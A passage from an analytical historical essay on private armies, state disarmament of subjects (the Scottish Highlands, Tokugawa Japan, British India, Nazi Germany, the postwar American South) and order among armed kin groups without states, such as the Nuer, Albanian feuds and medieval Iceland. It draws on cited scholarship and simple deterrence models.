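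Fear of the Western powers, which had forced unequal treaties on Japan, seems to have been enough to make the country's leaders want a single army, even though no foreign army had invaded. The pressure Tilly describes can therefore work before a war begins.

### Why Poland–Lithuania fell

Nobles in the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth kept their forces. The nobles made up less than a tenth of the population, but they elected the king and could lawfully form armed leagues against him. The richest families kept private armies of up to several thousand men. Armed resistance restrained the crown. When nobles rebelled against Sigismund III in 1606, he defeated them in battle but gave up his plans for a stronger monarchy. Nobles also fought one another, and in 1700 a league of Lithuanian nobles defeated the powerful Sapieha family in a private war.

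In 1717 parliament limited the Commonwealth's own army to 24,000 men, and it often had fewer. Prussia, with perhaps a quarter of the Commonwealth's population, had about 80,000 by 1740. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the whole country among themselves in three stages, in 1772, 1793 and 1795.

This looks like the reverse of Tilly's argument, since the ruler could not absorb his nobles' armies and neighbouring states then took over the country. But private armies alone cannot have destroyed the Commonwealth, which had kept its armed nobles for a long time without collapsing. Its troops occupied Moscow in 1610, and King John Sobieski led the army that broke the Ottoman siege of Vienna in 1683.

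The *liberum veto* probably did more damage than the magnates' private armies. From 1652 a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything it had passed. Only one parliament passed any laws during the 30-year reign of Augustus III. Without new taxes, the state could not have matched its neighbours' armies even if every magnate had disbanded his private army. The country had also lost perhaps a third of its people in the wars of 1648–67, its towns were poor, and it had few natural barriers against invasion.

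The Commonwealth's neighbours also worked to keep it weak. Russia and Prussia agreed in 1764 to preserve the elective crown and the veto. When reformers abolished the veto in 1791 and planned an army of 100,000, a group of magnates asked Catherine the Great of Russia to restore the old constitution. She invaded in 1792, and the second partition followed. Russia's regular army decided the war, and the magnates' private troops mattered little. The magnates' independence harmed the Commonwealth mostly because they could block taxes and ally with a foreign ruler.

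### Who gained and who lost liberty

The nobles lost some liberty when they lost their armies, since they could no longer threaten the king by themselves. Smaller landowners like the Pastons had more to gain, because a rich neighbour who could no longer besiege them had to sue them instead.

Whether everyone else kept their rights depended on who controlled the money for the king's army. In England, nobles' private armies faded before the crown had a large standing army or could tax freely, so Parliament could still refuse it funds. French kings had a permanent army and a permanent tax by 1445, and the Estates General did not meet between 1615 and 1789. Downing stressed that the sea protected England, which may explain much of this difference.

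French peasants had less to fear from private war, but they paid for the royal army and often had to house its soldiers. Japanese commoners gained the right to choose their occupation and own land outright, and in exchange they owed military service and a cash land tax. After 1877 former samurai increasingly campaigned for a parliament instead of taking up arms. They got one in 1890, though only about 1 per cent of the population could vote for it and the armed forces answered to the emperor.

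The nobles of Poland–Lithuania enjoyed liberty while holding extreme power over their serfs, including the power of life and death until 1768. Partition ended the nobles' self-government, but in the territory Austria took, Joseph II eased restrictions on serfs' marriage and movement in the 1780s, which the Commonwealth had never done.

France's Protestants lost the most from the end of independent forces. The Edict of Nantes of 1598 had given them freedom of worship in many places and let them keep garrisons in dozens of towns. Royal troops starved their main stronghold, La Rochelle, into surrender in 1628. The next year Louis XIII took away their remaining fortresses but confirmed their right to worship. His son revoked that right in 1685. By then the Protestants had no army to resist with, and about 200,000 of them fled the country.

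## How rulers disarmed their subjects

The French king took away the Protestants' fortresses after they had lost a civil war. Peisistratus likewise disarmed the Athenians after defeating them. They had driven him out twice, but about 546 BC he returned with mercenaries and foreign allies and captured the city. According to Aristotle's *Athenian Constitution*, he then called the citizens to a parade in full armour and spoke so quietly that they complained they could not hear. He invited them to come up to the entrance of the Acropolis, and while he went on talking, his men collected the arms and locked them in a nearby temple. He then told the crowd what had happened and advised them to go home and attend to their private affairs.

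Aristotle wrote roughly two centuries after the event, and the trick may be a legend, since Thucydides tells a similar story about Peisistratus's son. In both versions the tyrant already had power, and taking the weapons made him harder to remove.

To disarm people scattered over thousands of villages, later rulers had to find out who was armed, justify the order or offer something in return, collect the weapons and punish those who kept them. They exempted people they trusted, partly because the collectors had to be armed.

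### Why people hand in their weapons

A government can rarely search every house, so the risk of keeping a weapon depends on how many other people keep theirs. Let V be what a weapon is worth to a household, F the cost of the penalty, and K the number of households that the authorities can catch and punish. If n households refuse to comply, and n is larger than K, each runs a risk of K/n. A household keeps its weapon when

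V > F × K / n

Suppose that V is 10, F is 100 and K is 50. If 1,000 households refuse, each expects to lose 5, so they can all keep their weapons. If 400 refuse, each expects to lose 12.5 and is better off complying, and every household that gives in raises the risk for the rest. The tipping point is 500 households, where the expected loss equals V. Households that would all like to stay armed may therefore all disarm, because none wants to be among the few that refuse.

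A ruler can exploit this by dealing with one district at a time. Ten districts of 300 households each could safely defy him together, but each is below the tipping point if he brings all his men there. Rewards for informers raise K, while compensation or better protection from robbers gives people less reason to keep their weapons. A weapon kept to resist the government also loses value as neighbours give up theirs.

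### Three attempts to disarm the Scottish Highlands

Parliament tried to disarm the Highlands three times in 30 years, and only the last attempt clearly succeeded. Many Highland clans supported the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the exiled Stuart kings, and joined their rising in 1715. The table compares the laws, using texts from *George I., 1st Year, Chapter 54, 1715* (Random Scottish History, 2019), a later Random Scottish History page, and *Act of Proscription 1746* (Scottish History).

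| | 1716 | 1725 | 1746 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to disarm | Most people in the listed counties, all at once | Clans or districts, as officials summoned them | People or parishes, as officials summoned them |
| Inducement | Payment for the weapons of loyal subjects | Amnesty for having kept weapons until then | Amnesty for having kept weapons until then |
| Main penalty for a first offence | Fine of £5 to £40 | Forced service as a soldier overseas | Fine of at least £15, or forced service in America if unpaid |
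| Exempt | Peers, voters and some others | The same, plus anyone with a licence | The same, plus anyone with a licence |

General George Wade reported to the king in 1724 that the first disarming act had done more harm than good (*General Wade's Report on the Highlands*). Because the government was paying, valuers had set generous prices. Highlanders handed in broken guns, and people even imported useless ones from Holland to sell. Nobody had collected the fines, which most offenders were too poor to pay. Wade thought the hostile clans were better armed than ever, with 5,000 or 6,000 weapons, including some from a Spanish force that had landed in 1719.

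The clans also had ways of stopping their members from cooperating with the authorities. The Camerons swore on a drawn dagger never to inform on one another or take a reward for information about stolen cattle. In December 1723, a Cameron suspected of taking such a reward was called out of his hut at night and hanged near his door. The oath was about cattle, but the authorities must also have found it hard to search for guns in a clan that killed informers.

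Wade proposed to summon the clans one after another, backed by four battalions and about 300 Highland soldiers. He would begin with the Mackenzies, who were still paying rent to their exiled chief, and he suggested forgiving those payments if they submitted. Parliament passed the law he wanted, and The National Archives catalogue records that by 31 August 1725 he had reported that the Mackenzies had given up their arms. He then told the chief of the Camerons to do the same, in a letter held by the Lochaber Archive Centre. By November, according to The National Archives catalogue, Wade had heard that the Jacobites were sending agents to stop other Highlanders from complying.

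Electric Scotland credits Wade with collecting many usable weapons, although the Highlanders deceived him too. His success did not last, because the disarming powers of the 1725 act expired and the clans could hide weapons or buy more. When the Jacobites rose again in 1745, a senior Scottish judge wrote that the loyal clans had obeyed the law and had few guns, while the rebels had kept or replaced theirs. In his letter, which appears in The National Archives' *Disarming Act*, he blamed the act of 1716 for this difference. Disarmament had given the rebels, whom the government feared most, an advantage over the loyal clans.

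The government's army crushed the Jacobite rising at Culloden in April 1746, then burned houses and seized cattle. Army clerks estimated that as many as 4,500 people had surrendered their arms by the end of April, according to JDB1745's *Some names of the Jacobite prisoners taken up by British army troops*. The new disarming act took effect only in August. In 1748 officials posted notices on church doors telling each parish where and when to bring its weapons. They posted the notice for several of the Outer Hebrides only in Inverness, about 120 miles away.

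Millar, in *Note on the Proclamation for Disarming of the Highlands in 1746*, judged that the act achieved its purpose, and the clans never rose again. It is hard to say how much the act contributed, because Parliament also banned Highland dress and abolished the chiefs' courts, and the army recruited thousands of Highlanders for its foreign wars. The most important difference from the 1716 disarmament was probably the army's victory. Clans that had defended the king also had to disarm, and they complained that they could no longer protect themselves.

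### The guns that Japanese farmers kept

By 1588, Hideyoshi Toyotomi had conquered most of Japan. That year, after a serious revolt in the province of Higo in 1587, he ordered a sword hunt and forbade farmers to have swords, bows, spears or firearms. His edict, translated in Samurai Revolution's *The Haitōrei Edict*, openly stated that armed farmers might rebel or be harder to tax. It also promised that the metal would become nails and bolts for a great statue of the Buddha, which would benefit the farmers in this life and the next. In one county with about 3,400 households, officials took 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 700 daggers, or almost one blade per household, according to Samurai Archives' *Sword Hunt*.

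In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a professor of English, popularized the story that Japan had almost abandoned firearms for more than 200 years. Both sides of the American gun debate have used the story, but historians of Japan reject it. The historian Peter Lorge called Perrin's view "simply wrong", as quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*.

The evidence against Perrin is strong. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) summarises Japanese research showing that Hideyoshi's officials were mainly concerned with swords, which distinguished samurai from commoners. Farmers kept guns to shoot boar, deer and other animals that ate their crops. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its samurai had 200. In 1745 a group of mountain villages had 436 guns among 955 households. After a major revolt in 1637–38, the lord of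 Karatsu confiscated 324 guns from surviving rebels, but his successor returned them.

The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, mostly controlled how people used their guns. An ordinance of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in any village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water. Villages kept track of their guns, and one village stopped a man from using his because it considered him selfish. Farmers also needed weapons less once their lords could deal with bandits and boundary disputes. When farmers rose against their lords, usually over taxes, they fired guns as signals but rarely at people, and the lords generally did not shoot at the farmers.

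Farmers in Japan under the Tokugawa were well armed, yet they lived under hereditary military rule for more than 250 years. They could bargain over taxes, but they did not choose their rulers. This is a problem for the idea that guns keep a people free, and it means Japan cannot serve as an example of what happens when a people gives up its guns.

### Exemptions by wealth and race

England's Game Act of 1671 disarmed people below a certain level of wealth, at least on paper. With a few exceptions, such as the heirs of esquires, a man could keep a gun, bow or hunting dog only if he had land worth £100 a year or a long lease worth £150. The £100 threshold was 50 times the 40-shilling freehold that gave a man the county vote. The Act, published by British History Online as *An Act for the better preservation of the Game*, also authorised daytime searches of suspects' houses and the seizure of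 their guns.

The act's declared purpose was to protect hares, rabbits and game birds, but Blackstone thought the makers of such laws often also wanted to disarm the people. If so, this law was a poor way to do it, because it was enforced by landowners and their gamekeepers, who cared mostly about poaching. In a later act (vLex, *Game Act 1706*), Parliament began by admitting that the earlier laws had not even protected the game. The new act did not list guns among the forbidden equipment, and judges later ruled that a poorer man could keep one to defend his home. The 1689 Bill of Rights had left the property test in place, and Parliament did not abolish the test until 1831.

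In India, the British exempted people from arms laws by race. They passed a temporary arms law after the rebellion of 1857 and decided in 1860 to make it permanent. According to proceedings published by the Parliament of India, the chairman of the Legislative Council asked whether the government meant to disarm the country or only to restrict the carrying of weapons. He then drafted a clause that would let the government disarm particular districts.

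The 1860 law treated Europeans and Indians alike, which outraged the Europeans. Hansard's *HL Deb 15 March 1861 vol 161 c2037* records petitions from British residents who argued that the Bill of Rights entitled them to keep arms. The government gave way, and by December 1877, according to the Parliament of India proceedings on the bill that became the Arms Act of 1878, all Europeans, Americans and Anglo-Indians were exempt, along with selected chiefs and landholders, while most Indians needed a licence.

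The Indian Arms Act made another rebellion harder, but the British had conquered India long before they passed it. Mohandas Gandhi condemned the act, and in 1918 he urged Indians to earn its repeal by enlisting in the British army, much as other soldiers had tried to exchange service for rights. The government did not repeal the act, but it revised the exemptions from January 1920 and freed most weapons other than firearms from control in Bombay, as Roy records in *The Indian Arms Act Manual*. India won independence in 1947, mainly through mass politics and Britain's weakness after the war. Its elected governments have continued to license guns.

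### Whether disarmament leads to tyranny

People who believe that disarmament leads to tyranny usually cite Nazi Germany. The lawyer Stephen Halbrook, who has represented the National Rifle Association, makes the case in *Gun Control in the Third Reich* (2013). Germany's democratic government introduced a national licensing law in 1928 and allowed the registration of guns in 1931. After taking power in 1933, the Nazis used police records to find and disarm Social Democrats and other opponents. In the autumn of 1938 the Berlin police took 1,702 firearms from Jews. On 11 November, just after the Kristallnacht pogrom, the government banned Jews from having any weapons.

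The law professor Bernard Harcourt replied to earlier versions of this argument in a 2004 article on Nazi gun laws. He pointed out that the Nazis' firearms law of March 1938 loosened the rules for most Germans. They no longer needed a permit to buy a rifle or shotgun, the minimum age fell from 20 to 18, and many party officials needed no permit for handguns either. Harcourt concluded that the Nazis favoured gun ownership for Germans they trusted while disarming the people they meant to persecute. He also asked historians to study the question, because people on both sides of the American gun debate had done most of the research.

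Harcourt and Halbrook agree that the Nazis disarmed the Jews, and their main points can both be true. Weapons registers compiled by a democracy helped a dictatorship find the weapons, which is a danger of keeping such registers. But by 1938 the Nazis had already banned every other party and controlled the police and the courts. Disarmament left their victims more helpless, but it does not explain how the Nazis came to power.

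Several countries have restricted guns for nearly everyone and remained free. Britain began requiring certificates for rifles and pistols in 1920, partly because ministers feared a revolution. In 1928 it gave women the vote on the same terms as men, and in 1997 it banned almost all handguns. Australia bought back about 650,000 guns in 1996–97 and has held regular free elections since.

Postwar Japan is a more extreme case. By the end of March 1946, police acting on orders from the Allied occupation had confiscated 395,891 rifles, 384,212 hunting guns and 897,786 swords, according to Enomoto. Some people buried their weapons, but many gave them up after hearing rumours that the occupying troops had special detectors. The occupiers could have imposed a dictatorship on the disarmed population, but they wanted a democracy, and in April Japanese women voted in a national election for the first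 time.

Someone who believes that disarmament leads to tyranny could reply that a disarmed people is safe only while its government behaves well, and that a century of good behaviour proves little about rare disasters. That is reasonable, but it is a much weaker claim. It also applies mainly to laws that disarm nearly everyone, which mostly change the balance of power between citizens and the state. Disarming only one group also leaves it exposed to its armed neighbours, and the evidence of harm is better in those cases.

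### Black Southerners after the Civil War

Disarmament caused domination only if a group lost its weapons while it still had some power, and then lost that power as a result. Peisistratus, the British in India and the Nazis had all won before they disarmed anyone. The American South comes closer to meeting this condition.

About 180,000 Black men served in the Union army, and many bought their rifles when they left. In November 1865 Mississippi's white legislature made it a crime for Black people who were not in federal service to keep a gun without a licence, and gave confiscated guns to the informer. White militias in several states searched Black families' homes. Congress responded by disbanding most Southern militias and, in 1867, giving Black men in the South the vote. Black voters were a majority in Mississippi and helped elect a Republican government.

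By 1875 armed white clubs were attacking Republican meetings in Mississippi. Governor Adelbert Ames asked for federal troops, did not get them, and began forming militia companies, many of them Black. In October, fearing a massacre, he agreed to disband the militia in return for a promise that the coming election would be peaceful. His opponents broke the promise. In Yazoo County, which had a large Black majority, officials recorded seven Republican votes. The Democrats won the legislature and forced Ames out, and in 1890 a new constitution took the vote from nearly all Black Mississippians.

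The militia was probably only a weak obstacle to the white clubs, and the loss of its guns probably mattered less than the loss of federal protection. The clubs had more weapons and many Confederate veterans. At Colfax, Louisiana, in 1873, armed Black men defended a courthouse against a similar force. The attackers brought a small cannon and killed at least 60 of the defenders, many after they had surrendered.

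Once white Democrats were secure in power, they could disarm Black people with laws that did not mention race. In 1893 Florida began requiring a licence to carry a repeating rifle. In 1941 a judge on the state's supreme court wrote that the legislature had passed the law to disarm Black labourers, and that nobody had ever meant it to apply to white people.

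## Order among armed kin groups without a state

The Black men who defended the courthouse at Colfax faced attackers who had a cannon and little reason to fear punishment. Other people have lived beside armed neighbours for generations, with no government to protect them, and have usually escaped massacre. Their main protection was the likelihood that their relatives would avenge them. Anthropologists call this kind of revenge a feud when custom limits who may take it and on whom.

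Every society known to anthropology has had some peaceful alternatives to revenge, from gossip to formal judgment, according to *Toward the Evolution of a More Civil World*. In half of those societies, the largest political unit was a single band or village when outsiders first described them.

### When fear of revenge prevents an attack

Let G be what an attacker expects to gain, C the harm that retaliation would do him, and p the chance that it will come. He stays at home when

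p × C > G

Suppose a raid would bring in 10 cattle, but the raider would lose the equivalent of 40 if the victims retaliated. If he thinks retaliation is as likely as not, he expects to lose 20, which is more than the 10 he would gain, so he does not attack. The threat stops deterring him once he puts the chance of retaliation below 25 per cent.

Retaliation depends on the victims knowing whom to punish. If they can identify a night raider only 40 per cent of the time, and then strike back half the time, p is 20 per cent and the expected loss is only 8. Raiders are fairly easy to identify in a valley where people recognise one another's cattle, but much harder to identify in a large population of strangers.

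A victim with few relatives is in similar danger even when everyone knows who robbed him. If there is only a one-in-five chance that anyone will fight for him, the raider again expects to lose 8. The loyal Highland clans complained of this kind of weakness after they had to hand in their guns.

A surprise attack can also remove the people who would have retaliated. If it reduces C from 40 to 15, the raider's expected loss from an even chance of revenge is only 7.5. Fear then becomes a motive too. If a man sees a 30 per cent chance that his neighbour will strike first and cause him a loss of 50, attacking first saves him an expected 15 and gains him the 10 cattle. The total of 25 exceeds even the original expected loss of 20. His neighbour can reason in the same way, so they may fight although neither would have attacked someone he trusted.

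Many customs of feuding societies make sense as ways of making revenge more likely, or of stopping it once it has begun.

### Cattle for a life among the Nuer

The Nuer, about 300,000 cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, had no rulers of their own who could enforce a verdict. According to *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard 1940), a man who had killed someone ran to the home of a "leopard-skin chief", a ritual specialist in whose homestead nobody could shed blood. The chief cut the killer's arm to cleanse him and sheltered him, while the dead man's relatives watched for a chance to spear him if he came out.

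After some weeks the chief found out how many cattle the killer's family owned, then asked the dead man's family to accept cattle as compensation. Honour required them to refuse. The chief kept insisting, and might threaten to curse them, until they gave way, saying they did so only out of respect for him. The full price was 40 to 50 cattle. Once the killer's family had handed over about 20, its members could move around fairly safely, though the rest might take years to pay. The dead man's family used some of the cattle to marry a wife in his name, and prayed that she would have a son to avenge him.

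The chief gave both families a way to stop fighting without looking weak. He did not decide who was right, and *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940) points out that it would not have occurred to the Nuer to ask him to. In Evans-Pritchard's words, "The club and the spear are the sanctions of rights," and people paid compensation mainly because they feared violence if they refused.

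Avengers could kill the killer or any of his close relatives in the male line, but not his cousins on his mother's side. This collective liability made revenge easier, because a whole family with its herd cannot hide the way one man can. It also made identifying the exact killer less important and gave men a reason to restrain a violent brother. But it meant that an innocent man could die for his brother's crime.

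The system worked less well the more distant the two sides were from each other. A man who killed his cousin might owe only about 20 cattle, and the families settled quickly. After a killing between neighbours, the killer's side often sent a cow at once to keep the peace. Feuds between large sections of a tribe could go unsettled indefinitely, and nobody offered or expected compensation for killings between tribes.

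Evans-Pritchard's account of how Nuer feuds used to work relies partly on what people remembered, or thought ought to happen, rather than on what he saw. He lived among the Nuer for about a year and never heard anyone bring a case before a chief or tribunal. People told him that a broken leg was worth ten cattle, but he knew of nobody who had received such a payment except from a government court. The colonial government, which financed most of his research, had also broken Nuer resistance in a military campaign of 1928–30.

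### Why in-laws and neighbours wanted peace

Gluckman (1955), in *The Peace in the Feud*, argued from evidence on the Nuer that the customs which divide people also reunite them. A Nuer man had to marry outside his clan, so his wife's and mother's relatives belonged to other groups. He might also live and herd cattle with men of another lineage. If his kin began a feud with any of these people, he could no longer eat in their homes. Such cross-cutting ties gave many people on both sides a reason to press for a settlement.

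In the Germanic tradition, relatives as distant as third cousins were expected to join a feud, although probably only the closest took much part. According to TalkBank's *Alliance and Feud in Bilateral Kinship Systems*, the two sides often had relatives in common, who could mediate.

But cross-cutting ties also cause quarrels. Many Nuer disputes were about unpaid bride-price, which only people linked by marriage can owe each other. Which relatives live together also matters. When Keith and Charlotte Otterbein compared 50 societies in 1965, they found more feuding where related men lived close to one another and could easily gather to fight. A wife from the other side may want peace, but she can do little if her husband lives among his brothers and hers live far away.

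The political scientists Fearon and Laitin proposed another source of peace in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). In what they call a spiral equilibrium, everyone expects a dispute between two individuals to spread quickly to their whole groups, and fear of this makes people behave. With in-group policing, the victim's group leaves the offender's group alone because it expects that group to punish its own member. People usually know their own group's members better, so they are more likely to punish the right person.

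A spiral is dangerous when people make mistakes. Suppose two groups have 1,000 dealings a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of going wrong by accident. If any accident can start general hostility, the chance of a peaceful year is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. In-group policing can survive such accidents, as long as each group is willing to punish its own members and the other believes that it will. The Nuer combined elements of the spiral and in-group policing. Relatives had reason to restrain a man who might get them killed, but if he did kill someone, they sheltered with him under the chief's protection and helped to pay compensation.

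### Honour in the Albanian mountains

Albanian customary law had more detailed rules for revenge. The best-known version, the *Kanun* of Lekë Dukagjini, was passed down orally in the northern mountains until a Franciscan priest, Shtjefën Gjeçov, collected it in the early twentieth century. A man who killed in a feud had to turn the body on its back, place its weapon beside the head and tell the victim's family he had done it. This addressed one of the main weaknesses of deterrence, which is that victims' families may not know whom to retaliate against. The two families could then agree on a truce, or *besa*, during which the killer could even attend the funeral.

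Some versions allowed revenge only against the killer, while others allowed it against any man in his family, at least for the first day. Women were not legitimate targets. A host had to avenge a guest killed under his protection, so a traveller without relatives nearby could rely on a host's family for protection. But this rule could draw a household into a feud over a stranger.

Men in a feud could spend years shut up at home while the women worked the fields. Albania's communist government suppressed feuding, but the practice revived after communism fell, especially when the state nearly collapsed in 1997 and people looted more than 500,000 weapons from army stores. The government counted 45 feud killings in 1998 and one in 2009, but campaign groups gave much higher numbers.

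Albanians in neighbouring Kosovo showed in 1990–91 that a society can end feuds without a friendly government. The folklorist Anton Çetta and a group of students persuaded families to forgive about 1,000 feuds, mostly in public ceremonies. Many families agreed because they wanted Albanians to be united against Serbian rule. Sections of a Nuer tribe likewise put aside their feuds with each other when they fought another section together.

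### Testing honour with an insult

If a man ignores an insult, others may think he will also ignore a theft. A violent response to a small offence can then be a sensible way to protect his reputation, because it raises p for everyone who hears about it. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen used this idea to explain why white men in the American South kill more often in arguments than white men in the North. They argued that herders from the lawless borderlands of Britain had settled much of the South, and that herders need to look dangerous because livestock is easy to steal. In their view, this culture of honour outlived the conditions that had made it useful.

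In *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor*, Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues tested it on white male students at the University of Michigan. As a student walked down a narrow corridor, an accomplice slammed a file drawer, bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". The control group walked down the same corridor undisturbed. In the first experiment, 83 students then finished a story in which a man makes a pass at someone else's fiancée. In the second, the experimenters took saliva samples from 173 students to measure testosterone and cortisol, a hormone linked to stress.

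| | Insulted Southerners | Other Southerners | Insulted Northerners | Other Northerners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote or suggested a violent ending | 75% | 20% | 41% | 55% |
| Average rise in cortisol | 79% | 42% | 33% | 39% |
| Average rise in testosterone | 12% | 4% | 6% | 4% |

In the third experiment, a large man walked straight towards each student in the corridor. Insulted Southerners stepped aside when he was about 3 feet away, other Southerners at about 9 feet, and Northerners at about 5 feet whether insulted or not.

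The results are less consistent than this suggests. Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) notes that Southerners were not significantly angrier than Northerners in any of the three experiments, and that the hormone results were only just significant. Several other measures, including how students completed words and how large an electric shock they agreed to take, did not show the effect the theory predicts. The corridor result is much stronger statistically, but the audit reports no known attempt to repeat any of these experiments.

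In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues expected a public insult to have a larger effect than a private one, since honour depends on what other people think. It did not, and this may be the most awkward result for the theory. The experiments also took place in a country with police and courts, so even a successful replication would not show that a touchy sense of honour deters attacks in places without them.

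### Killings and the people nobody avenged

Some stateless societies had far higher rates of killing than modern states. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft estimated that the Gebusi of New Guinea killed more than 400 of every 100,000 people a year between 1940 and 1982. Richard Lee's count for the !Kung of southern Africa works out to about 29 for 1920–55. The world average today is about 6.

The Gebusi numbered only about 450, so two killings in a year would produce a rate above 400 per 100,000. Researchers also have to decide what to count, because without a state there is no clear line between murder and war. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Steven Pinker calculated an average of 524 war deaths per 100,000 people a year for a sample of stateless societies. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson replied that Pinker's separate list of archaeological sites favoured unusually violent places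 and counted some of them twice. Other critics noted that some of the dead in his sample of living peoples, such as the Ache of Paraguay, were killed by settlers.

These objections cast doubt on any single average, but they do not refute the high rates. It is more reasonable to conclude that rates of killing varied enormously among stateless societies. Some avoided constant killing, but widespread weapons and a duty of revenge did not reliably keep it rare.

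Most Gebusi homicide victims were suspected of sorcery. The community often agreed on their guilt, and their relatives rarely avenged them, so the killers had little to fear. Among the Nuer, a man from a strong lineage could take the cattle someone owed him, while a man from a weak one might never collect. Slaves were worse off still, since compensation for killing a slave normally went to the owner. An armed society of this kind protects people according to how many others will fight for them, and owning a weapon does little to make up for a lack of allies.

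### How poverty could buy peace

Even a successful balance of threats has a cost that no body count shows. Bates, Greif and Singh (2002), in *Organizing Violence*, model two equal groups with no government above them. Each divides its time T between work w, military preparation m and leisure l:

T = w + m + l

Its income is then

I = F(w) + sF(w′) − s′F(w)

The group produces F(w) and its neighbour produces F(w′). The group steals a share s of its neighbour's output and loses a share s′ of its own. Either share is zero if there is no raid. Military preparation lets a group steal more and lose less, but produces nothing.

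Suppose each group could produce 100, a raider could take 80 per cent of an undefended neighbour's output, and the raider would lose 40 in the lasting conflict that followed. A raid is worthwhile if the neighbour produces more than 50. Unarmed groups can therefore live in peace only if both stay poor, so each limits its output to 50 and spends the rest of its time at leisure. If both arm themselves well enough that a raider could take only half their output, each can safely produce up to 80. They may be better off despite the time they waste on training. Bates and colleagues conclude that people in a stateless society may have to stay poor to live in peace, and may have to invest in violence if they want to prosper.

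When kin groups are armed, keeping this peace involves regular displays of strength. Nuer men came to dances in war formation and stayed in an unbroken line throughout, ready to defend one another.

The article's historical cases are less convincing than its model. Its first two examples of stateless societies, thirteenth-century England and the Kikuyu of twentieth-century Kenya, were both under state rule. England had a king and royal courts when lords built up armed followings as wool made land more valuable. The Kikuyu, who fought over increasingly valuable land, were under British rule and took their disputes to court before they turned to violence. These cases show rising wealth causing conflict under weak or unjust states. The Tonga of what is now Zambia are a better example. They supported the campaign against British rule, but the anthropologist Elizabeth Colson found that they wanted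 to take over the government rather than abolish it, because they remembered having to defend their own lives and property.

The model also assumes that neither group can destroy the other, and it includes only two groups, so it cannot represent alliances. These assumptions leave out much of what happened in Iceland.

### Icelandic law without police

Iceland's settlers founded a national assembly, the Althing, around 930. It had a legislature and courts, but Iceland had no king, army or police force. Friedman's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* calls all Icelandic law civil in modern terms, because victims or their families had to prosecute every case themselves.

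Most killers who lost in court had to pay a fine to the victim's family. A man who refused to pay a fine could be outlawed, and anyone could then kill him and take his property. If he fought back, each injury he inflicted gave his opponents another case against him. A murderer could be outlawed even if he was willing to pay, as Friedman explains in a passage quoted in Isegoria's *Private Creation and Enforcement of Law* (2006). Murder meant a secret killing, so a man who promptly announced that he had killed someone was not a murderer. Icelandic law, like the *Kanun*, thus gave killers a reason to identify themselves.

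A victim could also transfer his claim to someone stronger. Friedman sees this as an answer to the objection that private enforcement leaves the poor defenceless, since a powerful man could gain by taking on a weak man's case and collecting the fine. William Ian Miller is less optimistic in *Bloodtaking and Peacemaking* (1990), a leading study of the Icelandic feud. He shows how much depended on finding powerful supporters, who could refuse to help or demand a lot in return. In *Eyrbyggja Saga*, a farmer whose slaves have been killed gives the chieftain Snorri a valuable wood in return for bringing the lawsuit.

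Miller also shows that opponents often preferred arbitration to a court judgment, because arbitrators could find terms that both sides would accept. Much of this evidence comes from sagas, and Perrin cautions in *Of Grey Geese and Burning Lawyers* that people wrote many of them down in the thirteenth century, long after the events they describe.

Some modern anarchists admire medieval Iceland, but Gogłoza criticises their reading of it in *Anarchist Visions of the Medieval Icelandic Non-State Socio-Political Order*. Icelanders had rulers of a kind in their chieftains, or *goðar*, who chose the judges and dominated the legislature. Every independent farmer had to attach himself to a chieftain.

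### Why Iceland's order lasted and what ended it

Iceland's system of chieftaincies survived for more than 300 years, partly because a farmer could leave his chieftain and join another. There were several dozen chieftaincies, so a chieftain who abused his followers or failed to support them in court risked losing them to a rival. Other chieftains could also combine against anyone who became too strong. The sea kept out foreign armies, so Icelanders did not need an army of their own, which a commander could have turned on them. The country was also poor, and few men could afford to keep many fighters who did not farm.

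Chieftaincies were private property, however, and a man could buy, inherit or receive as many as he liked. From 1097 Icelanders paid a tithe, and chieftains who owned churches kept part of the money. This gave some families a steady income that did not depend on their followers' goodwill. By the early thirteenth century about six families held most of the chieftaincies. In districts where one family held them all, a farmer had no rival chieftain to turn to.

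The remaining great chieftains fought one another with forces of hundreds of men, sometimes more than 1,000. King Hakon of Norway made several of them his retainers and encouraged them to bring the country under his rule. In 1241 one of them, Gissur Thorvaldsson, had the writer and chieftain Snorri Sturluson killed after the king turned against him. Friedman says the immediate causes of the collapse included the concentration of wealth and power and the imported idea of kingship, since the chieftains were now fighting over who would rule Iceland.

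Friedman estimated that even during this civil war, violence killed roughly 10 in every 100,000 Icelanders a year, about the same as the American murder rate when he wrote in 1979. The sagas probably left out many deaths among the poor, so the true rate may have been higher. Icelanders still considered the violence intolerable, and a farmer could also lose his food, horses and sons to a chieftain's campaign.

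Between 1262 and 1264 Icelanders agreed to pay tax to the Norwegian king, who promised in return to maintain peace and send six trading ships a year. No Norwegian army had to land. Within a decade, a new law code replaced the chieftains with royal officials.

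## Armed settlers and violence against outsiders

An Icelander who was attacked could turn to relatives, a chieftain and a court. Outsiders usually had no such protection from an armed community, whose members often stood to gain by attacking them. On several colonial frontiers, settlers shared power fairly widely among themselves while killing, enslaving or driving out their neighbours.

Fear of retaliation deterred many would-be raiders among feuding peoples. A settler who joined an expedition had much less to fear if the victims had weaker weapons, could not testify against him and could not vote out officials who ignored the attacks. He could also expect a share of the land, livestock and captives, and greater safety from future raids. A government could encourage such attacks by paying wages, supplying ammunition or promising land. It could also punish the attackers, but only if its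 officials were willing and had enough men nearby.

### New England and Virginia

In May 1637, during the Pequot War, about 80 militiamen from Connecticut and Massachusetts, with several hundred Native allies, surrounded a fortified Pequot village at Mystic and set it on fire. They killed at least 400 people, many of them women and children, and lost two of their own men. According to MDWiki's *Native American genocide in the United States*, the colonists sold some captives into slavery in the West Indies after the war and declared the tribe extinct, although it still exists.

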